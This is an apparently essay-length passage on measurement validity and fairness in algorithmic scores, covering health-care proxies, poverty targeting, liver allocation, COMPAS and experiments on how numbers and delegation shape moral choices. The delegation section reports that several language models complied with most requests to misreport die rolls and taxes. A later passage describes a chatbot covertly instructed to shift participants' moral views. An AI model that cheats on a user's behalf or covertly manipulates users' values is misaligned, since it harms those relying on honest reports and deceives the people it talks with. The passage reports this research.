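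A measure should be reliable, giving similar results while what it measures stays the same. A formula based on pupils' test scores rated Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Universal Credit, the British benefits system, added up the wages a claimant received over one month. If a monthly salary of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April, the claimant could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this by moving the start of the one-month period and checking whether the result changed.

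A reliable measure can still be wrong. The widow scores 38 however often the assessor fills in the form, and the choir never comes into it. Whether a measure is right is a matter of construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures of the same thing that researchers have already tested.
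- Discriminant validity: it doesn't also pick up something different.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that nobody used in building it.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports interesting hypotheses about the construct.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are ones that people can accept.

Suppose the ministry claims that its score measures how well older people are living at home. It could test convergent validity by having interviewers talk at length with 200 applicants and checking whether the interviewers' conclusions agree with the scores. It could also compare the scores of equally frail people who live near a hospital and far from one. If those far away score lower, the score is partly measuring distance. The formula could predict admissions very well and still fail both tests.

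The tests can mislead if researchers choose a poor comparison. Two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree closely because both count arrests, although police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. High accuracy can also hide a failure of discriminant validity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they do show who goes to the doctor often. Later work has applied the framework beyond risk scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for instance, uses it to assess language models that grade the output of other systems.

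To test content validity, people first have to say what belongs to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach call some constructs essentially contested, because people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A score can therefore differ from what matters for two reasons. People may agree about what they want to measure but find that the score doesn't capture it, which they can try to fix. Or they may disagree about what to measure, so that a score that satisfies some of them won't satisfy the others. One way to tell which is the case is to imagine having complete and accurate records of everyone's life and ask whether that would end the argument.

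### Health costs and illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

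The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and by that standard it treated Black and White patients alike. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. This happened because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample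 had insurance, but people also go without care because they can't get time off work, live far from a clinic or distrust doctors, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Leaving race out of the software's inputs didn't prevent the fault, which lay in the outcome the software predicted.

The researchers then trained three new formulas on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the results for the 3 per cent of patients each formula ranked highest.

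| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three look respectable on the usual tests, and a designer could defend any of them, but the last puts nearly twice as many Black patients in the group as the first.

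Enrolment decisions did little to correct the error, although doctors knew their patients and could enrol people the software hadn't selected. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the paper reports no statistically significant difference between the two. Choosing the sickest patients at each level of the score would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules that the researchers couldn't observe may partly explain this result, so it isn't clear evidence that the score narrowed the doctors' attention. But it is a reason not to rely on people later in the process to make up for a bad proxy.

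Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, and it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried predicting a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They were planning to build improvements of this kind into a later version of the product, so the paper shows that the change reduced the disparity in the company's data, but not that hospitals received it.

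This is a clear case of a repairable gap, because hardly anyone would say that a sick patient needs less care if she has been getting less. But repair doesn't settle whether to use avoidable costs or chronic conditions, which depends on whether the programme is mainly for preventing emergencies or for managing illness. Counting conditions is also flawed, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from extra help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns about this assumption when it distinguishes ranking by risk from ranking by benefit.

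### Finding poor households

Governments that want to give money to the poor often have no reliable record of who is poor, because many people work informally and their earnings fluctuate. For decades, governments have used the proxy means test, which estimates a household's standard of living from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as housing, schooling, work and possessions. They can now identify the poor more cheaply using mobile phone records. Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, compares the results from two countries.

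During the pandemic, Togo paid emergency cash through its Novissi programme. Officials used satellite images to find poorer districts and phone records to predict which subscribers were poor. In rural areas, this method identified 47 per cent of poor people, while choosing by area alone identified 33 per cent. In 2025, Emily Aiken and four colleagues compared phone records with a proxy means test in Bangladesh. Phone records identified 32 per cent of the poorest households, while the proxy means test identified 52 per cent.

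These findings are compatible because the Togo study compared phone records with a cruder method than the Bangladesh study did. A government can learn more from phone records than from a map, but less than from a visit to the house. In Bangladesh the researchers judged each method by how close it came to what households consume. A government that has time to interview households can close much of the gap between its estimates and their actual consumption.

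There may be good reason not to interview households, since interviews cost money that could have gone to the poor. Suppose interviews and phone records each select the same number of households, but interviewing takes 38 per cent of the budget and phone records cost almost nothing. Each household selected by interview then gets 62 per cent of what it would get under phone records. The poorest households receive about the same total either way, because paying 52 per cent of them at that reduced rate costs as much as paying about 32 per cent of them in full, which is roughly the share that phone records reach. If interviews take more than 38 per cent of the budget, phone records deliver more money to the poorest households. But phone records give larger sums to fewer of these households, and some people would rather reach more of them with less.

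The figures also don't show who is missing from the data. In Togo, 15 per cent of people lived in households without a phone, and the programme required one, so improving the model of phone use would not help to reach them. Someone who sells food from home or works only at harvest may also barely appear in wage or tax records. Average accuracy can therefore rise while the method keeps missing the same households. This too could in principle be fixed, for example by letting people register in person, but an official who looks only at average accuracy has no reason to try it.

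Using a measure can also change what people do. Indonesia made cash payments to poor households in 2005, 2008 and 2013, and in the later rounds it ranked households partly by their work. In the first year after those rounds, formal employment fell by about 8 per cent, mostly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. They may have feared that a registered job would disqualify them from future help, although the payments didn't depend on earnings. The effect was modest and soon passed, but it was still a failure of consequential validity, because a programme meant to reduce poverty gave some people a reason to avoid better jobs.

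### Years of life from a donated liver

British doctors used to offer livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the patient in greatest need. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant replaced this for most adults with a national score. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim was to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind the score in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long the same patient would survive after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score combines the two predictions to estimate what the patient would gain.

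The designers had little long-term data, so they counted only the first five years of survival. Suppose a man of 65 would die in one year without a transplant and live another 12 with one, while a woman of 30 would die in three years without one and live another 35 with one. He would gain 11 years and she would gain 32. With the five-year limit, he scores 5 − 1 = 4 years and she scores 5 − 3 = 2, so he comes first. The score leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain, because those years come after the fifth.

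Patients' groups and doctors saw the effect in which patients got offers. TechInformed relays a BBC report that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. The score can't explain the whole difference, because Age Discrimination Info notes that younger patients also waited longer before 2018. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations quote research that modelled the score directly and found that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease.

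NHS Blood and Transplant has already adjusted the score to correct one fault. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records that the scheme's monitoring committee was worried about how many offers patients with liver cancer were getting. Statisticians re-estimated the models and simulated the results, and NHS Blood and Transplant reported that cancer patients would get more equitable access. It updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In April 2025 the patient organisations asked whether the adjustment for cancer had worked.

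They also asked the authority to look beyond five years, now that it has more data. Better data would improve the forecasts but wouldn't settle how many future years to count. With a short limit the liver score tends to favour older patients, and without one it would probably favour the young. The American kidney committee dropped a ranking by total years gained after critics called it age discrimination. The choice of limit therefore depends partly on what the old and the young owe each other.

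The organisations' other main request was for the score to include quality of life. One patient described itching so constant that they could hardly sleep, work or do basic tasks at home. Such a patient may survive for years on the list, which lowers their score because those years count as time they already have. The organisations accept that quality of life is hard to compare across diseases. Even with a good way to measure it, someone would have to decide how many months of one patient's life to give up to spare another a year of such itching.

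In March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a formal review of whether the scheme should continue or change. NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect on 3 October 2025, lists two changes, to how many livers a centre may accept at once and to the rules for splitting a liver. Neither deals with age or the five-year limit. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

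### Fairness measures that conflict

Fairness is a construct too, and designers measure it in several ways. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, the American score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same for everyone, because Black and White defendants with high scores reoffended at the same rate. The two claims were about the same data and didn't contradict each other.

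Suppose a welfare office uses a score to choose which claims to investigate, and 1,000 people claim in each of two districts. In both districts, 80 per cent of the claims the score flags are fraudulent (its precision), and it flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims (its detection rate). The districts differ only in the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, which is 50 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second.

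| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All claims flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Honest claims in total | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An honest claimant in the first district is four times as likely to face an investigation, although the score is equally precise and equally thorough in both. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and v the precision, the false-positive rate is

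b/(1 − b) × d × (1 − v)/v.

When two groups have the same detection rate d and precision v, their false-positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal or no honest claims are flagged. The office could lower the first district's false-positive rate to 5 per cent by flagging only 125 claims there, 25 of them honest. Precision would still be 80 per cent, but the office would catch only 100 of the 500 fraudulent claims, so the detection rates would no longer match.

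Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute have different ideas of fairness. A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would never reoffend cares about his chance of being wrongly held, and he can fairly object if that chance depends on his race. Jacobs and Wallach also worry that people affected by the scores will find a debate about values hard to follow when it is put in mathematical terms.

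Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness has good reasons to combine the various measures in a weighted sum, and applies the method to COMPAS data. This gives a consistent way to compare formulas but doesn't settle the weights, on which a judge and a defendant would disagree.

Some of the conflict may come from faulty records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ by more than the true ones, and better records would shrink the gap between the error rates. So it makes sense to check for measurement errors first. But as long as the true rates differ and the score is imperfect, some conflict is mathematically unavoidable and still requires a choice.

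A 2025 joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. In tests on past cases, the model, Smart Check, wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers removed most of this difference by reweighting the past cases. But in a 2023 trial on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project.

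These failures were largely technical, and another city with more data might avoid them. But a council representing welfare recipients had objected to the project itself, and success wouldn't have answered that objection. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, similarly argues that a system can satisfy every statistical test of fairness and still be predatory if its purpose is punitive, and that equal rates of suspicion don't justify mass surveillance of the poor. His main example is the Dutch child benefit affair, where the system treated low income and dual nationality as signs of fraud. Removing nationality from that model would have repaired one fault but left open whether a state should search for fraud by ranking poor families at all. That is a question about aims, and the defenders of such searches also have an aim, which is to protect public money.

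### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think such faults are too common to handle one at a time. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on the predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argue that people should consider any system that does this illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids a set of recurring flaws. They read 387 news reports, competition descriptions and other documents, found 47 systems in use, and picked the eight with the most serious consequences, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the paper's four authors. They then took seven criticisms from more than 100 papers and checked whether each applied to the eight systems.

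The cases above illustrate two of the criticisms, that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision and that the recorded outcome may not be the one people care about. Wang and colleagues add that the people in the training data often differ from those the system later scores, that many social outcomes can't be predicted well, and that adjusting the formula can't remove unequal performance between groups. They also say that people change their behaviour in response to the score, and that a proper appeals process uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. In the 2024 version of their paper, they conclude that predictive optimisation doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

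Their method can support a claim about serious cases, but it can't show how common the flaws are, because they chose the eight systems for their consequences and the criticisms for the challenge they posed to developers. It also provides little evidence about the alternatives to these systems. A caseworker who decides whom to investigate is predicting too, and in Meehl's comparisons people usually predicted no better than a formula. But an agency doesn't always need a prediction. It can help everyone below an income limit, or whoever has waited longest, and critics of prediction may reasonably prefer such rules because applicants can see what they have to show.

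The obvious reply to Wang and colleagues is that a bad proxy can be replaced with a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "label biases are fixable", and they removed much of the disparity by changing the outcome the formula predicted, without any new statistical technique. An agency that had abandoned prediction because of the first formula would have lost the use of the better one.

That success depended on favourable conditions. Nearly everyone agreed that care should go to the sick. The hospital recorded illness separately from cost. The researchers had access to the formula's inputs, goal and results, which they describe as rare because companies usually keep such systems private. The reply is much weaker where one of these conditions fails. Togo's phone records contained nothing about people without phones, so nobody could have found those people by studying the records more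 carefully. Changing the proxy also doesn't help an applicant who wants to appeal but has no one to hear the appeal.

When people disagree about the goal, a better proxy is better for only some of them. Even if the transplant authority adopts a ten-year limit and forecasts survival perfectly, a patient of 65 can still object that it is forecasting the wrong thing, and a patient of 30 can object that ten years is too short. Wang and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on the developer, which works well for the forecasts because a developer can supply evidence about them. But a developer has no special standing to decide how to weigh one patient's years against another's, so the transplant authority would have to justify the limit to both patients itself.

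## Experiments on how numbers and delegation change moral choices

A score may change how an assessor decides, even if the ministry has justified the proxy to everyone it affects. Comparing scores with outcomes can't detect this effect. Psychologists and economists test for it by randomly assigning people to groups and giving each group the same choice in a different form, so that the form explains any systematic difference between the groups' choices.

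### The same facts in figures and in words

L. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people for *Does counting change what counts?* and registered their predictions in advance. Participants usually chose between two options, each better on one attribute. Some saw the first attribute in numbers and the second in words or pictures, and others saw the reverse.

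In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel for a holiday. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half the participants saw the ratings as 5.0 and 3.0 and the prices as rows of cash symbols, four for Luxe and one for Milton. They knew the range of prices, so they could work out that each symbol stood for $100. The other half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6 per cent chose Luxe, compared with 33.0 per cent in the second.

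Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". They think it happens largely because people find numbers easier to compare than words or pictures, and give more weight to whatever they can compare easily. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the scores were written as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial plan if benefit was given in numbers, compared with 75.0 per cent if efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent. Making the numbers harder to compare therefore removed the preference for the quality given in numbers, and may have reversed it. In another experiment, the effect was weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers, but people's actual ability with numbers made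 no detectable difference.

The experiments gave little support to some other explanations of the effect. Participants comparing restaurants did not seem to assume that the quality given in figures was the more important one, since about as many called cost more important when cost was in figures (72.4 per cent) as when travelling time was (76.4 per cent). The effect also persisted when participants had a key translating the words into numbers, and when they had to wait ten seconds before choosing.

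The tendency to give more weight to information shown in figures persisted when money was at stake. Participants hired one of two workers and earned a bonus based on that worker's score in a quiz. They saw each worker's results in a maths game and in a game about judging angles. The maths result better predicted the quiz score, and participants who saw the angles result in figures earned 6 per cent less than those who saw the maths result in figures. Figures can therefore improve a decision if they draw attention to the information that deserves more weight.

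These results support the narrowing version of the displacement claim, in which people still decide but attend mainly to what the system counts. They don't support the redefinition version, because people's opinions about what was important didn't detectably change. An assessor's file that records "three falls" and "misses her choir" gives one fact as a number and the other in words, as the hotel listings did. Assessors usually consider one applicant at a time, but that may not prevent the numbers from swaying them. In an experiment described in the *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, each person saw only one hotel. Of those who saw Luxe, 72.4 per cent would book it when its rating was given in figures, compared with 40.2 per cent when its price was given in figures.

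Most of the choices were hypothetical and took a couple of minutes. When the researchers moved a choice between charities to social media, only 236 people took part, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Chang and colleagues also leave open whether the effect shrinks or reverses in moral trade-offs, where people may find figures distasteful and rely too much on words.

### Whether to put a number on everything

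The ministry might try to fix the assessor's file by scoring company as well as safety. In one experiment directly relevant to this, 2,000 people were asked which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the firm (95 per cent against 80), and the other was more likely to stay (90 per cent against 70).

| Qualities in figures | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
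|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Staying only | 21.8% |

The difference between "both" and "neither" was not statistically significant. Presenting both qualities in figures, or both in words, therefore seems to remove most of the bias. That is a good reason to expect a score for company to help the widow, provided it measures company reasonably well. A bad measure would presumably gain as much weight from being a number as a good one.

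But the remedy covers only the considerations that get a number. If the ministry scores safety and company, the widow's slow mornings are still described in words, beside two figures instead of one. The experiments compared only two qualities at a time, so they can't show what happens to a third. If ease of comparison causes the bias, though, the third should lose weight to both of the others. The ministry could add a score for slowness, but particularists would expect the next widow's case to depend on something else. Scoring more considerations would then remove the bias among those scored, but might worsen it against everything else.

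The ministry could instead replace all the figures the assessor sees with words, and keep the figures in its records so that it can still check its forecasts against what happened. She would lose some precision, and somebody would have to decide where "moderate risk" ends and "high risk" begins.

### How much weight a score gives to risk

The hotel experiments changed how facts were presented, while a risk score adds a forecast. Someone who sees a score may decide differently because it changed her estimate of the risk, as intended, or because she now gives risk more weight relative to everything else, which amounts to a policy change that nobody debated. Many experiments can't separate these two effects. For example, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) studied how a score changes lay people's predictions of re-arrest,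 but not what they would do with those predictions.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment to tell these effects apart. They recruited 2,140 people online. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans. The instructions explained that factors besides risk also mattered. Everyone read short profiles, and a random half also saw a computer's estimate of the risk, without any recommendation.

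Three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the others only estimated the risk in each case. Green and Chen didn't ask anyone to do both, because asking people to estimate risk would have made them think about risk. They took the average estimate for each case as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They could then test whether decision-makers treated the same perceived risk differently when they had a score.

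In the loans task, the score lowered participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. If they had cared about risk as much as before, they should have refused far fewer loans, but refusals went from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, an applicant's chance of refusal was 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it.

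Green and Chen's fitted curves also imply that the risk of default at which participants were equally likely to refuse or approve a loan fell from about 69 per cent without the score to about 52 per cent with it, though few cases were that risky. This threshold is 1/(1 + r), where r is how bad a default is compared with refusing someone who would have repaid, so r rose from about 0.45 to about 0.9. Participants behaved as if a default had become twice as bad relative to a mistaken refusal, although nobody had told them that it had.

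In the bail task, participants remained equally likely to detain or release at a perceived risk of about 45 per cent, but their decisions depended more on risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and rose by 8.7 points at 60 per cent. A defender of scores could welcome this as greater consistency, but it also suggests that other considerations, such as the harm detention does to a family, had less influence on decisions.

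Green and Chen used simulations to compare these results with what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. The change in how much weight people gave to risk raised loan refusals from 14.9 to 23.2 per cent. In the bail task, it reduced detention for both Black and white defendants, but by less for Black defendants, so the racial gap in detention widened from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

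The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score gave less support to basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. As in Chang and colleagues' restaurant experiment, what people said they valued poorly predicted how they chose. An official whose judgement had narrowed in this way couldn't report it if her manager asked.

Green and Chen measured perceived risk on different people from those who made the decisions, which weakens the method. The estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and so had more reason to follow the score. If the decision-makers trusted the score less, they saw more risk in the loans than the analysis assumes, and some of their apparent caution was doubt about the score. This problem matters less for bail, where the score hardly changed the average estimate. But a score can also bring people's estimates closer together. The average then describes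 each decision-maker better, which could by itself make decisions look more dependent on risk. Green and Chen say their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

### Setting a goal instead of stating a rule

The people who write an objective function tell a machine what to achieve and leave the method to it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this makes it easier to do wrong. In their first study, 597 people had ten private die rolls to report, and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three left the reporting to a machine:

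| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among the roughly half who did.

Köbis and colleagues propose that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. People have to spell out the lie when they write "if I roll a 1, report a 6", but not when they turn a dial towards profit and let the machine misreport the roll. Similarly, a minister who would never write "give less help to lonely people" might comfortably write "minimise hospital admissions".

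This bears on relocation, the view that judgement moves from the assessor to whoever sets the goal. In the experiment, people who set a goal were much less likely to stay honest than people who had to state each action. If designers behave similarly, moving a decision to them may make it easier to bring about results that they wouldn't have been willing to spell out. (The rule-writers were also less honest than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected, so delegation may matter even when the instructions are exact.)

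The dial is an imperfect comparison. Someone who chose one of the five positions between its two ends may have meant to compromise rather than lie. Changing the labels at the ends made little difference to the results. The stakes were also at most 60 cents, and participants gained personally from cheating, whereas an official who sets a target may gain nothing from it.

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for at least some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Human agents often refused to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

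Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants owed 35 per cent of their earnings to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The models complied with about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Warnings generally reduced the models' compliance. The most effective was an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added to the user's own instructions. A general reminder about honesty would be easier to use but was less effective. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems may comply at different rates.

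The agents' responses are among the better experimental evidence that delegating to machines can displace moral judgement. If a manager tells her assessors to mark everyone who dresses slowly as independent, some of them will probably object. If she gives the same instruction to a program that complies, nobody between her and the person being assessed has a chance to refuse. How much protection that person loses depends on how often human subordinates would have refused, and in these experiments they refused more often than not.

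### Advice and the loss of moral skill

Advice from language models can also influence moral judgement. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave people a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. The advice was for or against the sacrifice, came with or without reasons, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified moral adviser. The paper reports that the advice influenced people even when it gave no reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used groups of only about 41 people, concludes that a model's reasons can sway people because people see the model as unbiased and knowledgeable about ethics.

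In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot discuss a wrongful act with each participant for about five minutes. They told it to raise the participant's rating of how wrong the act was if it was low and lower it if it was high, without revealing this aim. The changes were lasting, according to the title. People can change their moral views, even permanently, without becoming worse at moral reasoning, and a conversation that brings up a neglected consideration might improve their reasoning.

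Research on responsibility often concerns how other people assign blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), for instance, is about how people punish someone who acts selfishly after taking advice. Blame is a poor measure of whether an assessor exercised judgement, because observers may excuse her for following a score even if she thought hard about it, or blame her even if she had no real choice.

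Direct experimental tests of whether people lose moral skill are hard to find. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* cites one quasi-experimental classroom study as consistent with technology displacing human contact and reflective work. This falls short of showing that people who once judged well came to judge badly because a machine had judged for them. Vallor's argument that moral skill fades without practice may well be right, but for now it depends mostly on a comparison with other skills.

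One obstacle to studying the loss of moral skills is that they are hard to measure. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes three pilot studies of exercises meant to strengthen moral reasoning in people who supervise AI. It reports promising signs but says the effect on participants is difficult to measure. It also suggests that researchers can more easily describe the quality of a decision process than judge a moral decision right or wrong. A test of skill loss could therefore record whether assessors notice missing information, look for other options and consider who else a decision affects, both before they start using a score and some years later.

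### From online participants to trained officials

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were lay people, and most took part online. Green and Chen give two reasons to think their results might extend to professionals. Earlier research found that judges have many of the same biases as lay people, and that financial professionals can be more susceptible to some of them. Lay people in Green and Chen's earlier experiments also responded to risk scores with racial biases like those other researchers had observed among judges. In simulated sentencing, 340 judges who saw a risk score became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a rich one. This shows that a score can change professionals' decisions, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a change in their estimates from a change in how much they cared about risk.

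Chang and colleagues found that people who are comfortable with numbers more strongly favour whatever is expressed in figures. Officials who work with scores every day are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people. Training officials to read statistics might therefore fail to remove the bias, or even strengthen it.

On the other hand, an official has a professional identity to protect and may resent a tool that seems to monitor or replace her. She may also use it for her own purposes. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Officials also have different information from participants in the bail task, who read a profile with seven facts. The home-care assessor has spent an hour and a half with the widow. A person's story can be more vivid than any statistic, so the assessor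 may be less likely to overlook the choir after meeting the widow than after reading a line of text about it.

Green and Chen's score was also only a prediction, whereas the widow's score of 38 comes with a level of care attached. The researcher Alex Albright told the Minneapolis Fed that predictions and recommendations need separate study because they may change decisions differently. An experiment that shows people only a percentage could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of a score paired with a recommendation.

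A ministry could test fairly cheaply how numbers affect its own staff by giving assessors case notes that differ in only one phrase. Half would read that a widow takes "three hours" to dress, and half that she takes "most of the morning". If the first group recommended more help, the ministry would know that the wording of its forms affects the care people get, but it would still have to decide which group was right.

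## Officials who work with scores, with and without power to overrule them

Child protection offices in several American counties show their staff a risk score and let them decide. Australian aged care assessors also work with an automated result, but since November 2025 the law has not let them change it. These cases provide evidence on whether officials keep using moral judgement when they have a score, and on what happens when their judgement no longer affects the outcome. The evidence on how well they judge is less favourable.

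### Caseworkers who see the score last

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Douglas County, Colorado, a team of caseworkers discusses the report and the family's history, then decides whether to investigate. During a trial, the county randomly chose some teams to look at a score after this discussion and before the final decision. The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by their predicted chance of removal from home within two years. A formula calculates it from 460 predictors, mainly based on the family's earlier contact with child protection and its use of public benefits. At the time, the chance of removal was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20.

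For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. Researchers seldom see what officials say to each other while deciding real cases. Most have had to rely on hypothetical cases, interviews or records of outcomes.

When the score agreed with the team's view, nobody questioned it. Somebody usually remarked on the agreement and the team moved on. Teams largely ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how many children at each score were likely to go into care, but no team in the transcripts used this information to choose a level of risk that justified an investigation.

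Teams talked most about a score when it surprised them, and they usually explained why it was wrong. They said it relied too much on a family's past and missed recent events such as a divorce, and they suspected it gave too much weight to alcohol. They also knew things the formula didn't include, such as whether the person reporting was a parent in a custody dispute. One team closed a case with a score of 19 after a caseworker pointed out that the boy wasn't malnourished, had soap and had eventually got home from school.

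Not all 207 reports went to teams with the score. Among those that did, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, its members talked again about some cuts that might have come from scratching, and changed their minds. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to contact colleagues already dealing with the family. Overall, the scores had no statistically significant association with the decisions.

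The caseworkers went on talking about custody, counselling and soap after they had seen the score, which is good evidence that it did not narrow their judgement in that office. It probably helped that they had formed a view before they looked, and an office that showed the score first might get a different result. They treated the score as one more thing to discuss and did not resist the tool on principle, although one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

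The transcripts give less reason to think that the caseworkers judged well. The score never takes the current report into account, but the caseworkers objected to this only when the score differed from their own assessment. Some expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the formula didn't use them. Scores weren't associated with decisions, perhaps because the caseworkers had to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation, and a forecast of removal from home may have little bearing on that. Or the caseworkers may have been sending investigators to the wrong families. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, and they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, where the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

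### Whether the decisions were any better

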